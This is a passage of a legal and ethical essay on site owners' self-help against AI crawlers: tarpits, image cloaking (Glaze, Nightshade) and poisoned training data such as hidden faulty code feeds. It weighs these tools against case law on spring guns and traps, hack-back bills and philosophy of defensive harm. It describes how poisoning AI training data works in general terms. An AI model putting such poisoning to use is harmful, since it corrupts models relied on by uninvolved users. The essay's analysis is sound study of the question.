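Developers also have practical reasons not to sue. The owner's lawyers would ask what was in the training set, where it came from and how the developer filtered it, and developers facing copyright suits are unlikely to want to disclose this. Winning against a person who runs a small website would probably yield little money. Ormerod and Laird observe that businesses are generally reluctant to report computer crimes because doing so reveals weaknesses in their security. The absence of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that developers think the tools are lawful.

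### Could a misled user sue?

A programmer who copies a faulty answer from a chatbot would find it hard to show which page caused the fault, for the same reasons the developer would. A patient physically hurt by false medical advice is the user most likely to have a strong claim.

American law protects people who publish false information without knowing that it is false. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify safe mushrooms, but ate a deadly species and needed liver transplants. The publisher had neither written nor edited the book. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product for which a publisher is automatically liable, and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The judges feared that ruling otherwise would discourage people from sharing ideas.

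Winter would protect a site owner whose honest page contained a mistake that a chatbot repeated. It would give much less protection to someone who knowingly published false medical pages. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American judge-made law, a person is liable for the physical harm that results when someone relies on his statement and does something dangerous, if he knew the statement was false and should have realised it was likely to have that effect. A patient who read the pages directly could have a strong claim. A patient who got the advice from a chatbot would also have to show that it came from those pages. That could be possible if the advice were unusual enough to appear nowhere else, or if the chatbot had fetched the page while answering and named it.

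Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and in Winter the Ninth Circuit suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A programmer harmed by faulty code could argue that the code was a tool, not an idea. But the site owner never sold or offered it to her, and she could have tested it before using it. Her loss would also usually be financial, and courts are slower to award damages for financial loss than for injury.

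Criminal penalties also rise when people are hurt. In the United States, a defendant who recklessly causes serious bodily injury through a transmission that damages a computer faces up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies. In Britain, a separate offence added in 2015 covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage, including human illness, and carries a life sentence where there is a threat to life. In both countries, prosecutors would first have to persuade the court that publishing a false page was an offence against the collector's computer. For false medical pages, they might well find ordinary fraud or homicide laws simpler to use.

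### Makers and users

The law treats writing a tool differently from running it. Gergely Nagy wrote Iocaine and Aaron B wrote Nepenthes, but other people install these programs on their own servers and decide what to do with them. The American statute has no separate offence of supplying tools for the damage it prohibits, so a prosecutor would need to show that the maker had helped with a particular offence or conspired to commit it. The statute also rules out private suits for negligent software design.

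Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as Ormerod and Laird explain, it is an offence to make or supply a program intending that someone use it to commit one of the act's main offences. Supplying a program is also an offence if the supplier believes such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years. According to the government's notes on the law, the prosecutor must prove the case for at least one particular copy, so it is not enough that the supplier believed some proportion of copies would end up in criminal hands. Nagy's liability would therefore depend on whether using Iocaine is an offence, which again raises the question of the crawler operator's consent.

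Germany similarly forbids making programs whose purpose is to commit data alteration or computer sabotage. In 2009 its Constitutional Court read this ban narrowly, excluding programs that are merely suitable for crime. Glaze is well outside the ban, since its purpose is to stop people imitating an artist. Nightshade is harder to place because its user guide calls it an attack, but its makers can say its purpose is to make developers pay for licences.

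Poison Fountain's developer both made the trap and runs it. The faulty documents come from his own server, so he causes the transmissions himself, and he has stated his aim in public. Site owners who send crawlers to the feed also take part. They have joined a shared project with a declared purpose, so a prosecutor could more easily describe them as conspirators than people who each downloaded Nepenthes and ran it alone. If the developer switched from toy programs with swapped branches to code that opens a security hole, the site owners would be sending that to crawlers too, possibly without knowing it.

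## What does the law of traps and self-help allow?

A site owner accused of harming a developer's computers could reply that he was defending his property. Lawyers call such a justification a *privilege*, because it makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. A farmer relies on one when he takes a trespasser by the arm and leads him off the land. But site owners set up defenses that act on whatever arrives while nobody is watching, and judges have argued for two centuries about how far a privilege covers that. Most of the arguments concerned spring guns, which fire when somebody touches a wire. These older decisions offer only an analogy for tarpits and poisoned data.

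### Spring guns

In 1820 the Court of King's Bench in London decided Ilott v. Wilkes. A man went into a wood to gather nuts, knowing that the owner had set spring guns there, and stepped on a wire that set one off. The judges rejected his claim. Mr Justice Holroyd reasoned that a man who knows about the gun and sets it off has fired it himself. Yet the court accepted that an owner standing in his wood would have had no right to shoot trespassers, even after threatening to do so. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, objected that a trespasser who knowingly takes a risk hopes to escape injury, so he has not consented to it.

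The ruling caused an outcry, and in 1827 Parliament banned the guns. Much of the Commons debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *HC Deb 23 March 1827 vol 17 cc19-34*, was about whom they hit. Charles Tennyson, who proposed the ban, called the spring gun an "indiscriminating machine" and said that every victim he knew of had been innocent. Charles Barclay, a member who set guns on his own land, described how his under-keeper stumbled over a wire while chasing a woodcock and lay waiting to die, unaware that Barclay had ordered the shot removed. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, feared that crime would rise without the guns, but he voted for the ban because they seldom hit a poacher.

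Defenders of spring guns valued them as a deterrent. Sir John Shelley had never set one and only put up a board saying that he had. An opponent of the ban argued in the UK Parliament's debate on the *Spring Guns Bill* that deterrence "was as completely obtained by hitting an innocent man as a guilty one". Parliament still made it a crime to set a gun or similar engine with intent to kill or seriously injure, except inside a house at night. The ban did not cover milder devices. In 1857 a man lost a claim under the act after a wire set off a loud explosion that knocked him down and slightly hurt his face, because nothing showed that the device was likely to cause serious injury.

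Bird v. Holbrook was decided in 1828, but the shooting happened before the ban on spring guns, so the judges had to rely on the common law. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden almost a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he set a spring gun with wires across the paths, about fifteen inches above the ground, and put up no notice. Bird climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl, was injured by the gun, and won his case. Mr Justice Burrough reasoned that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Chief Justice Best, who had sat in Ilott v. Wilkes, thought the missing notice was the important difference between the two cases. He reasoned that a gun nobody knows about deters nobody, so Holbrook must have set it to hurt people.

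The best-known American case is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney had inherited an unoccupied farmhouse, and for ten years intruders broke its windows and stole from it. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha persuaded him to lower it to the legs. He later said he was "mad and tired of being tormented". Five weeks after they set the trap, Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the bedroom door and lost much of the bone and flesh of his lower leg.

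Katko pleaded guilty to larceny, paid a $50 fine and then sued the Brineys. A local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that human safety matters more than property, so the Brineys could not use a shotgun trap to shoot someone they would not have been allowed to shoot in person. Justice Larson, dissenting, thought the jury should have decided whether the couple meant to shoot anyone, since both had testified that they only wanted to frighten intruders away. Iowa's legislature later made it a crime to set such a device if it can cause serious injury (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017).

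Katko was a thief and the Brineys were his victims, but they still had to compensate him for the injury their spring gun caused. An owner who proves that a developer wronged him therefore needs more than that for a defence.

### Why it matters that a device cannot judge

Bohlen and Burns explain that a guard can see who is coming, tell him to stop, and use no more force than it takes to remove him, while a fence or an unattended gun does the same thing to everyone. In Virginia, a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who was checking the shop's door. A South Carolina court held in 1921 that an owner is liable when a spring gun shoots a harmless intruder, even if the man behaved so suspiciously that a guard would have taken him for a burglar. The guard would have a defence because he honestly believed the man was a burglar. When a gun fires by itself, nobody is there to form that belief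 or notice that it is wrong, so the person who leaves a device to act alone bears the risk of its mistakes.

Burrough's rule is not exact, and Bohlen and Burns doubt that it was ever a general principle. Barbed wire scratches people taking a short cut, though the owner would have no right to scratch them in person. Courts allow the wire because the injury is slight and no owner can patrol a long boundary. For deadly devices, the law can be stricter than the rule. According to the commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Use of force for the protection of property*, the state used to let a device do whatever its owner could have done in person, but now forbids deadly devices altogether. Whether an owner may leave a device unattended depends mostly on how much harm it would do to the wrong person.

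Tarpits and poison feeds also act on everyone who meets a condition. Iocaine sends its maze to visitors that match a description, so an ordinary reader with an odd browser may get nonsense and be confused for a moment. A tarpit owner can use robots.txt as a better test, since ignoring the file in effect marks a crawler as an intruder. An owner who sends crawlers to faulty code can apply the same test to the crawlers, but not to the programmers who later use a model trained on that code.

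We can also apply Burrough's rule by imagining both owners at a keyboard, answering the crawler's requests by hand. The tarpit owner could reply slowly and tediously, since nobody has a right to prompt and sensible answers from a stranger. The second owner would be handing over a program he knew was broken and hoping the recipient would trust it. That comes close to deceit, for which American courts award damages when the victim justifiably relied on a false statement. A developer that copies millions of pages without reading them would have trouble showing that its reliance was justified, but the second owner's conduct is still no easier to defend if he does it in person.

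### Devices that do not threaten life

Milder rules apply to devices that are not likely to kill or seriously injure. Courts often follow the second Restatement of Torts (1965), which sets three conditions in section 84. The device must be reasonably necessary to protect the property from intrusion. Its use must be reasonable in the circumstances. And either people customarily use such devices for that purpose, or the owner must take reasonable care to let likely intruders know about it. The Model Penal Code, which the institute behind the Restatement drafted as a pattern for state criminal laws, has a similar list in section 3.06(5). It is more generous to the owner, because reasonableness depends on the circumstances as he believed them to be.

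Both rules excuse injuries to people, and a tarpit injures no one, so a privilege that covers a torn trouser leg and a cut shin ought to cover a slowed program as well. Section 3.10 of the Model Penal Code supports this conclusion. It lets someone accused of damaging property rely on any privilege that would protect him in a civil suit, unless the law defining the offence deals with the situation or plainly rules the privilege out.

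A more serious obstacle is that both rules concern intruders, and the courts in the scraping cases mostly did not treat a crawler on a public page as an intruder. The tarpit owner is in the strongest position, since a crawler that overloads a server may commit trespass to chattels. He can also argue that his maze lies off the public path. In a Minnesota case of 1916, a woman who had come to a house on business cut across the lawn to her car and tripped over a wire that the owner had strung to stop short cuts. She lost because she had left the ordinary way out. A robots.txt file marks the permitted path in much the same way, but under the internet standard the file is not a form of access authorisation, and a court might follow the standard.

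The illustrator hardly needs a privilege to cloak her own pictures. Courts ask for a justification when someone has done a recognised harm, and being disappointed by a free picture does not count as one. If she used Nightshade to change what the model draws for everyone, she would have to meet the same conditions as the other two.

Self-help must be necessary. The tarpit owner has asked crawlers to keep out, as Hawaii's statute requires before anyone uses force, unless asking would be useless. A developer's lawyer would say that the owner could have blocked the crawlers. The owner would reply that crawlers change their names to get around blocks, and he may be able to prove it from his logs. Necessity is much harder to show for an owner who serves faulty code, because the code doesn't stop a crawler from taking every genuine page too. He could claim that the risk of poisoned data will frighten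 developers off, as Shelley's board frightened poachers, but a threat deters only people who know about it, and his links are hidden.

He might also say he is responding to the copying of essays he published years ago. The law gives people some right to take back what others have taken. *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 100* allows an owner to use force to recover a movable object under certain conditions. The Model Penal Code requires, among other things, that he act at once or in fresh pursuit, or else believe that the other person has no claim of right to the object. Poisoning a model doesn't recover anything, because the essays stay in the training set. It only makes the developer worse off, which is punishment.

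To judge whether a device is reasonable, Bohlen and Burns compare the injury it is likely to cause with the value of the property interest it protects. A tarpit burdens the crawler's operator with some thousands of slow downloads, while it may save the owner's site from collapse, so the comparison favours the owner. The owner must also build the tarpit with care. American courts held landowners liable when cattle on a public road became entangled in barbed wire that was loosely strung or had no visible top rail, but accepted properly built fences. A tarpit that is not marked off limits in robots.txt resembles the loose wire, since it catches search engines and archives that would have stayed away if asked.

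An owner who joins Poison Fountain cannot make this comparison, because a stranger controls what the device contains. A court would probably ask how he could have weighed the device's harm.

### What a warning does

The last condition requires that the device be customary or that people have notice of it. Custom counts because people already know to expect the device. In *Quigley v. Clough*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, rejected a trespasser's claim over barbed wire and pointed out that hundreds of people used the wire without malice. Spring guns were not customary. A speaker in the UK Parliament debate *HC Deb 21 June 1825 vol 13 cc1254-69* said that if every landowner set them, everybody would know to stay on the road, but only about one landowner in 20,000 did.

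The lawyer Jonathan Bick has called AI poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique". If it is novel, it isn't customary, so anyone who relies on the condition has to give notice. Tarpits may become customary sooner, since Cloudflare offers its maze even to non-paying customers. A crawler's operator could then expect to meet one, as a trespasser expects barbed wire on a farm.

Many site owners would say that robots.txt is their notice, but the file does not normally describe what is on the pages it closes. The Brineys' signs had the same flaw. One stood 35 feet from the house, but the court still recorded that they had posted no warning of the gun. To satisfy the condition, an owner would have to say that the closed pages contain generated or false text, and say it where crawler operators can be expected to look. UK Parliament's *HL Deb 04 March 1825 vol 12 cc922-5* records a complaint in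 the House of Lords that travellers could read a notice about spring guns by day but not by night. A warning on a page that only human visitors open would have a similar fault. If the warning is in robots.txt, however, an operator who chooses not to read the file has little reason to complain.

Such a warning doesn't hurt the tarpit owner, because he wants crawlers to leave. It would make the faulty-code feed useless, because a developer who knew about the code would discard it. An owner who has to keep a device secret for it to work is not using it to keep anyone out, so Best's reasoning about the tulip garden applies fairly strongly to the feed. The illustrator's case falls in between. If she states on her portfolio that the pictures are cloaked, a hobbyist might look elsewhere, but a determined forger would know what to remove.

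A warning does not give anyone the right to cause serious harm. In Katko v. Briney, the court quoted the first Restatement of Torts, which says an owner cannot gain a right to injure people by announcing that he will. Likewise, the publisher of false medical pages could not protect himself with a disclaimer at the bottom saying that some of the advice is wrong, at least if he expected a chatbot to repeat the advice without the disclaimer.

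### Bait, poisoned food and dye packs

Poisoned data is meant to leave with the taker, unlike spring guns and barbed wire, which stay where the owner put them and don't harm people who keep away. The older law has closer comparisons for it than Bird v. Holbrook, the case about a spring gun in a tulip garden.

In Townsend v. Wathen, an English case of 1808, a landowner baited traps with strong-smelling meat so near a road and a neighbour's land that passing dogs caught the scent. The neighbour's dogs went into the traps, and he won damages. Lord Ellenborough saw no real difference between luring an animal by an instinct it cannot resist and dragging it into the trap by hand. A crawler follows links about as automatically as a dog follows a smell, and Poison Fountain's hidden links exist for crawlers to follow. But a person wrote the crawler's program and could have told it to obey robots.txt.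 Dog owners can likewise read warnings, and in 1841 a court denied compensation to a man whose dog had run onto a spike in an English wood where the landowner had put up notices about the spikes he had set for dogs.

An American court gave less weight to a warning. In *Johnson v. Patterson*, decided in Connecticut in 1840, a man whose neighbour's fowls kept straying onto his land told the neighbour that he would put down poison, and did so. The birds died, and he had to pay. The judges rejected *Ilott v. Wilkes* as a product of England's game laws, which they traced to a time when poachers in the king's forests could lose their eyes. This is the strongest precedent against the claim that people may put whatever they like on their own websites, because the man lost even though he was on his own land, had suffered a real trespass and had given notice.

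The fowls ate the poison themselves, but anyone who leaves poisoned food for a thief has to consider that the thief may share it or sell it. American law sometimes excuses people who accidentally hurt a bystander while defending themselves. In *Schultz v. Elm Beverage Shoppe* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's rule that a defender is liable to a third person if he should have realised that his act put that person at unreasonable risk. The court also made allowance for urgency, because the case arose from an armed robbery. A site owner who poisons his data faces no such emergency and has time to think about who will use the model. But he could argue that, unlike a defender whose bullet hits a bystander, he harms users only through a developer who chose to sell the product without checking it.

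Supporters of poisoning may prefer to compare it to a *dye pack*, a device disguised as a bundle of notes that bank clerks slip into the money they hand to a robber. Soon after it leaves the bank, it bursts and stains the money with bright dye. The device is hidden, leaves with the thief, spoils what he took, and is widely accepted. However, it spoils the bank's own notes, and the dye shows everyone who later sees them that something is wrong, so a shopkeeper can refuse a stained note.

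A cloaked picture works somewhat like this when the forgery comes out visibly muddled, and so does a tarpit's text, which is obvious nonsense. Poison Fountain's faulty code is different because it looks sound. It is more like a bank giving robbers convincing counterfeits. The shops that accepted the notes would lose money, and the police would want to question the bank.

Banks also give robbers notes whose serial numbers they have recorded. These damage nothing and help prove who had the money. Similarly, a site owner can plant an invented phrase on a page and later ask a chatbot about it, which may show that the chatbot's developer took the page. This form of self-help raises few of the difficulties in the cases above, though it gives the owner evidence without protecting the page.

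### Kill switches, decoy files and hacking back

American lawmakers have faced several proposals to let private parties use electronic force. The first ones concerned software vendors remotely disabling customers' programs. In 1990, during a payment dispute with the cosmetics company Revlon, the software firm Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and switched off the warehouse system. This disrupted Revlon's shipping for about three days. Revlon sued, and the companies settled.

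The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act of 1999, a model law for the states, addressed vendors who shut off software after a breach. Section 816 allowed this only if the customer had separately agreed to the term permitting it and the vendor had given fifteen days' notice explaining the alleged breach. Even then, the vendor could not act if it had reason to know that the shutdown would seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm third parties uninvolved in the dispute. After criticism, the drafters changed the model in 2002 to prohibit such shutdowns. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the act, so it binds few people. But it shows how much the drafters required even of a vendor with a signed contract and an unpaid bill. A site owner who poisons data has no contract, gives no notice and cannot switch the effect off when the dispute ends.

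Record companies did something closer to poisoning around 2002, when they hired firms to fill file-sharing networks with decoys. These files had the names of popular songs but contained silence, noise or a repeated piece of the chorus. The companies wanted to make stealing music so tedious that people would buy it, much as the Nightshade team hoped to make licences cheaper than scraping. Listeners complained, but the practice went on for years without a law authorising it. Someone who downloads a song without permission and gets noise loses a few minutes and knows at once what happened.

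The industry wanted to go further and interfere with the networks themselves. In July 2002 Representative Howard Berman introduced a bill to protect copyright owners from liability for blocking, diverting or otherwise impairing the unauthorised trading of their works. A copyright owner could not have deleted files from anyone's computer and would have had to tell the Justice Department beforehand what technology it would use. It would have lost protection if it caused more than $50 of damage per incident to a file trader's other property or, with a narrow exception, if it caused loss to people who were not trading files. The bill died in committee.

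Berman's proposal would have suited the tarpit owner well, apart from the paperwork it required. It would have done little for the owner of the faulty-code feed, because his code harms programmers who took nothing. The record companies' decoys don't settle his case either, because the noise they put under the names of their own songs reached only the people who asked for those songs.

Security teams also use decoys called *honeypots*, systems that look valuable and exist to attract intruders so that their operators can study them. Bradley (2019), in *Legal ramifications of anti-hacker honeypots*, reports American researchers' warning that operators may break privacy law by collecting personal data about intruders, and may be liable if a hacker uses the honeypot to reach and damage other systems. Even a trap that only watches can therefore cause its owner legal trouble, and a tarpit that records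 its visitors' details calls for the same caution.

The boldest proposals would have let victims of hacking enter the attacker's computer, which is known as *hacking back*. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's system to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack, provided that they told the FBI first. They could not destroy other people's data there, injure anyone or endanger public safety, and the attacker could still sue them. Neither version passed. Opponents mainly feared that victims would strike the wrong machine, since hackers usually work through other people's computers. Like a spring gun that shoots the keeper's boy, a victim hacking back could harm an innocent party, such as a hospital whose server the hacker is using.

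The limits in Graves's bill are better evidence than its failure, because more bills fail because of a crowded calendar than on principle, and its sponsors were the people in Congress most friendly to self-help. One part of the bill would have protected the owner of a file that reports its location after being stolen, but only if the file did not destroy data or impair the essential functions of the thief's computer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which did pass, let companies take defensive measures on their own systems but excluded any measure that substantially harms somebody else's.

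A tarpit that lets the crawler leave whenever its operator likes could probably pass both of these tests. A few pages of faulty code might pass too, because they have no measurable effect on a model, but an owner whose poison worked as he hoped would fail them.

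## When may you damage a wrongdoer's system to stop the wrong?

Legal disputes about traps assume that owners may use some force against intruders, and concern how much. Philosophers of defensive harm ask why an attacker has no complaint when his victim hurts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common justifications for harming someone who hasn't agreed to it. The first is that the harm is the lesser evil. An engineer may turn a runaway trolley away from five people even though it will kill one man on the other track, but that man keeps his right to life, so many people think somebody owes compensation for his death. The second is *moral liability*, which means having lost, through one's own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a particular way. A man who tries to murder a rival out of jealousy can't claim damages when the rival hurts him in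 self-defence, and he may not hit back.

Even if a wrongdoer is liable to defensive harm, the victim's defence must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful method would stop the wrong as well. It must also be proportionate to the wrong it prevents and have a reasonable chance of success. Most of the literature is about killing, and someone who damages a model to protect her data needs a much weaker justification than someone who shoots an attacker. But the developer has property rights too, and anyone who deliberately damages its property must explain why those rights don't count.

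### A developer that thinks it is in the right

Suppose that training on the illustrator's pictures does wrong her, which judges and philosophers dispute. The developer's lawyers had advised that the training was lawful, and its managers believed them. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, considers threats that people pose in good faith. He imagines a man whose car breaks down and whose identical twin is an escaped murderer. When the man knocks at a house to ask for help, the frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The resident's mistake is reasonable, yet most people think the man may kill the resident if he can't save himself in any other way. McMahan also imagines a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control by bad luck and heads for a pedestrian, who can stop it only by blowing it up.

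Judith Jarvis Thomson would allow the victim to kill in both cases. In her view an attacker is liable because he will otherwise violate the victim's right, whatever he believes. Kimberly Ferzan thinks attackers are liable only if they are blameworthy, so neither the resident nor the driver is liable. McMahan requires only responsibility, and he thinks the driver is responsible because she chose to drive, knowing that this carried a small risk. Jonathan Quong thinks the resident is liable but the driver is not. He argues that careful driving is a justified practice that denies nobody's rights, whereas the resident treated an innocent man as if he had no right to life.

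The developer is more like the resident than the driver. It meant to copy the pictures, and any mistake it made was about whether the illustrator had a right to refuse. Thomson, McMahan and Quong would therefore all hold it liable. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, counts among "minimally responsible threateners" people who reasonably but wrongly believe that a risky activity will cause no wrongful harm. Some philosophers object that so little responsibility cannot cancel anyone's right to life. The objection is much weaker when the victim's defence only spoils a picture or wastes an hour of the other side's time.

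The developer might have an excuse only on an account that requires blame. Even that excuse is incomplete, because a company can be blameless in its view of the law and still have sent its crawler past a file that barred it.

Good faith may also affect how much harm a wrongdoer is liable to. McMahan thinks liability comes in degrees, so a developer that disguises its crawler would be liable to more harm than one that took careful legal advice. Quong thinks the limit depends instead on the importance of the right under threat. He imagines two muggers, one of whom acts under mild pressure from others, and finds it odd that this mugger's victim should have to use less force. Quong's view would be easier for a site owner to apply, because the owner can see from server logs what a crawler did but not what its operator believed.

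Some developers are not liable. McMahan describes a villain who secretly rigs a phone so that its owner's next call will set off a bomb. The owner isn't responsible for the threat, because he had no reason to suspect it. A university laboratory is in much the same position if it trains on a collection whose supplier has certified every picture as licensed. If the supplier lied and the collection contains the illustrator's poisoned pictures, the damage falls on people who have lost no rights.

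A developer could also admit that it wrongs sources and argue that the benefits of AI outweigh the wrong. McMahan's example is a pilot in a just war who must bomb a factory, although the blast will kill civilians across the border. McMahan thinks the pilot keeps his rights because he is justified, but that the civilians may still shoot him down to save themselves. He thinks outsiders must not take sides. Helen Frowe would not let even the victims defend themselves. On McMahan's view, if AI training were justified on these grounds, the illustrator could still defend her pictures, but volunteers who had lost nothing would have to stay out. The developer would have to show, however, that it couldn't have got the same benefits by paying sources or leaving out those who refused.

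### After the data has gone

McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, separates four reasons for harming a wrongdoer: defence, compensation, reprisal and desert. Defence has to avert a harm, compensation has to make up for one, and reprisal has to deter future wrongs. Only desert depends solely on the past, so it doesn't require the harm to achieve anything. In his example, a murderer is holding down a lever to send a trolley into his victim. She can send a painful electric shock along the track, but it won't save her because he has strapped himself to the lever. If the shock also deters nobody, asserts nothing and isn't deserved, McMahan thinks it wrongs the murderer.

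The owner who sends crawlers to faulty code because a developer took his essays three years ago is in a similar position to the woman on the track. The copying is over, and his code can't take the essays back. He might answer that the developer wrongs him every day it profits from the model, so damaging the model would reduce a wrong still in progress. But his essays account for almost none of that profit, and he would be damaging the rest of it too.

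Crawlers also come back, and if a developer collects the forum's new posts every week, a tool that spoils the next collection is defensive even if it can't undo the last one. The illustrator's cloaks pass this test for any picture she hasn't yet published. If strangers are using an image generator to imitate her now, and this wrongs her, she could also defend herself by making the generator's next version fail whenever somebody types her name. Making it fail on unrelated requests, such as a drawing of a dog, would need some other justification.

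Reprisal is probably closer to what many people who poison their data have in mind, including the Nightshade team, which hopes to push developers to buy licences. McMahan sets two limits on reprisal. The harm can't be much greater than the original wrong, and it can't be excessive for the deterrence it is likely to achieve. A developer that never notices the harm, or never connects it with the data it took, has no reason to change. An owner who keeps poisoning data anyway is punishing the developer, and has to be right about both its guilt and the penalty without anyone checking.

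Some philosophers defend resistance that cannot succeed. A man surrounded by killers, with two bullets left, can't save himself, yet most people think he may shoot. Frowe and others explain this as a defence of his honour or moral standing. Someone whose data poisoning has no measurable effect could say the same. In *Necessity and Liability* (2016), Bowen argues that honour cannot justify substantial unnecessary harm. He adds that if the purpose is to express something, we need a reason why hurting the attacker does this better than a harmless alternative. A site owner has such an alternative, because he can publish what he thinks of the developer on the same site.

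### Destroying the attacker's weapon

The closest philosophical argument for sabotage comes from environmental ethics. In 2017 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya claimed responsibility for burning construction machinery on the Dakota Access oil pipeline and using cutting torches on the pipe itself. Courts sentenced them to eight and six years in prison, respectively. Manson (2024) argues in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* that such acts can sometimes be right. Destroying property is normally wrong, but a person may destroy an attacker's weapon to defend themselves or somebody else. Manson argues that if a pipeline threatens people's lives through climate change, destroying part of it can also literally be defence.

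Manson then limits the argument with conditions from just war theory. The saboteur must be preventing a violation of rights, with a reasonable chance of success, by proportionate means and as a last resort. She may target property but never people. Because the activity she disrupts is usually legal, she also faces the democratic objection that citizens settle their disagreements through law, and that someone who breaks things out of private conviction forces that conviction on everyone else. He answers that she must appeal to a value nobody may reject, such as basic human rights. A claim that animals have the same right to life as humans would fail, because too many people disagree with it.

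The illustrator has trouble meeting this test. Reasonable people disagree about whether training without consent wrongs her, so she can't treat her answer as binding on everyone. Sources have a stronger case when the public has already accepted their claim. Manson thinks well of Sea Shepherd, a group that obstructed Japanese whaling ships in the Southern Ocean, partly because the whalers were hunting in an official sanctuary and governments had failed to enforce their own treaties. A European photographer whose machine-readable opt-out a commercial developer has ignored can make a similar argument, since her legislators have already decided the question. The tarpit owner doesn't need this argument, because almost nobody thinks a crawler may overload somebody else's server.

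The comparison with a weapon also fits some tools better than others. A crawler that slows a site to a halt does the harm itself, and a trap that delays the crawler stops the harm. An image generator that imitates the illustrator's work might also count as the weapon. A general model that writes code for millions of people does not itself harm the owner of a forum whose posts it was trained on. Damaging that model is more like cutting a town's water main because the water company laid a pipe across your garden without asking. Your grievance is real, but the people drinking the water didn't cause it.

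Manson's examples help rank the tools. In 2016 five activists closed the emergency valves on four pipelines that together could carry up to 2.8 million barrels of oil a day from Canada into the United States. They warned the operators first and broke little besides the chains on the valves. Manson prefers this to arson and notes that it can be just as effective. A tarpit is like closing a valve, since it breaks nothing and the operator can end it at once by calling off the crawler. Faulty code is closer to the cutting torch, because its damage lasts until somebody finds the code, and the people who hide it give no warning.

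Manson's treatment of success is less convincing. The activist group Stop Fossil Fuels estimated that Reznicek and Montoya caused about $6 million of damage, less than a sixth of one percent of the pipeline's budget, but delayed the pipeline by about two months and kept 30 million barrels of oil from flowing. Manson admits that no single act will stop climate change, but answers that an act may still be a necessary part of a promising strategy. But people can describe almost any futile act as part of a strategy. The activists who closed the valves had a real one, since they acted together in four states and planned to argue in court that climate change had made their action necessary. Minnesota's courts allowed that defense, although the judge acquitted the activists there before they could present it. Users of a poison feed would need evidence that the feed has affected some developer's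 conduct, and so far nobody has shown that it has damaged a model.

Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, compare Nightshade with spectacle frames designed to confuse face-recognition cameras, whose wearers can claim to be opting out of data collection. They argue that even if scraping is lawful, creators have no obligation to cooperate with it. This is Hohfeld's point about liberties again. You may refuse to lend a neighbour your ladder, but that doesn't entitle you to saw halfway through the rungs and leave it out for him. In the same way, the argument justifies a cloak but not a tool that spoils a model for everyone.

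### Three cases in numbers

We can see how the conditions work together by putting invented figures on them. Let L be the loss that the source would otherwise suffer, p the chance that the act averts it, and C the cost to whoever is taking the data. The protection that the source can expect is then p × L. Philosophers generally allow a victim to do more harm to a liable attacker than he threatens to do to her, though they give no exchange rate. Suppose that the cost may be up to ten times the expected protection:

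C ≤ 10 × p × L

All the figures below are illustrative, and they leave out harm to bystanders.

| Act | L | p | p × L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator cloaks her pictures | $10,000 | 1 in 5 | $2,000 | $50 |
| Site owner runs a tarpit | $2,400 | 1 in 2 | $1,200 | $5 |
| Site owner serves faulty code that hardly works | $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 cent | $20 |
| Site owner serves faulty code that ruins a model | $1,000 | 1 in 2 | $500 | $20 million |

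The illustrator expects to lose $10,000 in commissions to forgeries. Her cloak stops the one forger in five who gives up when the result looks bad, and it wastes an afternoon of his time. Even if it had only a 1 in 100 chance of stopping a forger, she could still expect it to save her $100. If the cloak fails altogether, the forger loses almost nothing, so a weak cloak can hardly wrong him, though it may waste the illustrator's time.

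Crawlers cost the tarpit owner an extra $200 a month, and his maze has a 50% chance of sending them away. The maze could cost their operators two thousand times as much and still be proportionate. He also benefits from every crawler that leaves, whatever the others do.

That isn't true of the owner who objects to the copying of his essays. McMahan discusses a victim with one bullet who faces two murderers. If she shoots the first, the second will kill her a moment later. He thinks that shooting the first is disproportionate because it gains her only that moment. Frowe objects that the victim at least prevents that man from killing her. If McMahan is right, an owner whose essays nine developers already have prevents very little harm by keeping them from a tenth, so causing $1,000 of damage is disproportionate.

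The last two rows show the main difficulty with poison. Faulty code that hardly works has no reasonable chance of success, since the owner can expect a cent's worth of protection while the developer's engineers spend $20 of their time removing it. Code that works well enough to force the developer to train the model again is far out of proportion, because the cost is 40,000 times the expected protection. Even if we added $10,000 for the insult of being ignored, the limit would rise only to $55,000, far below the $20 million cost. That $20 million is probably too low, because harm to a business spreads to workers, buyers and investors who have done nothing to deserve it, as Bellaby (2023) points out in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*.

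Faulty code of middling strength doesn't solve the problem. A cloak or a tarpit can protect the owner without hurting anybody much, but faulty code works only if it hurts the developer enough to change what it does, so its chance of success rises with the damage. If the developer knew which site was causing the trouble, the damage could be tiny. One forum may be worth a few cents to a developer with billions of pages, so a few cents' worth of trouble should be enough to make it leave that forum alone. But the code is hidden, so the developer sees only a worse model. To avoid the faulty code, it would have to filter everything or stop collecting from the web, and only enormous damage would make it stop collecting.

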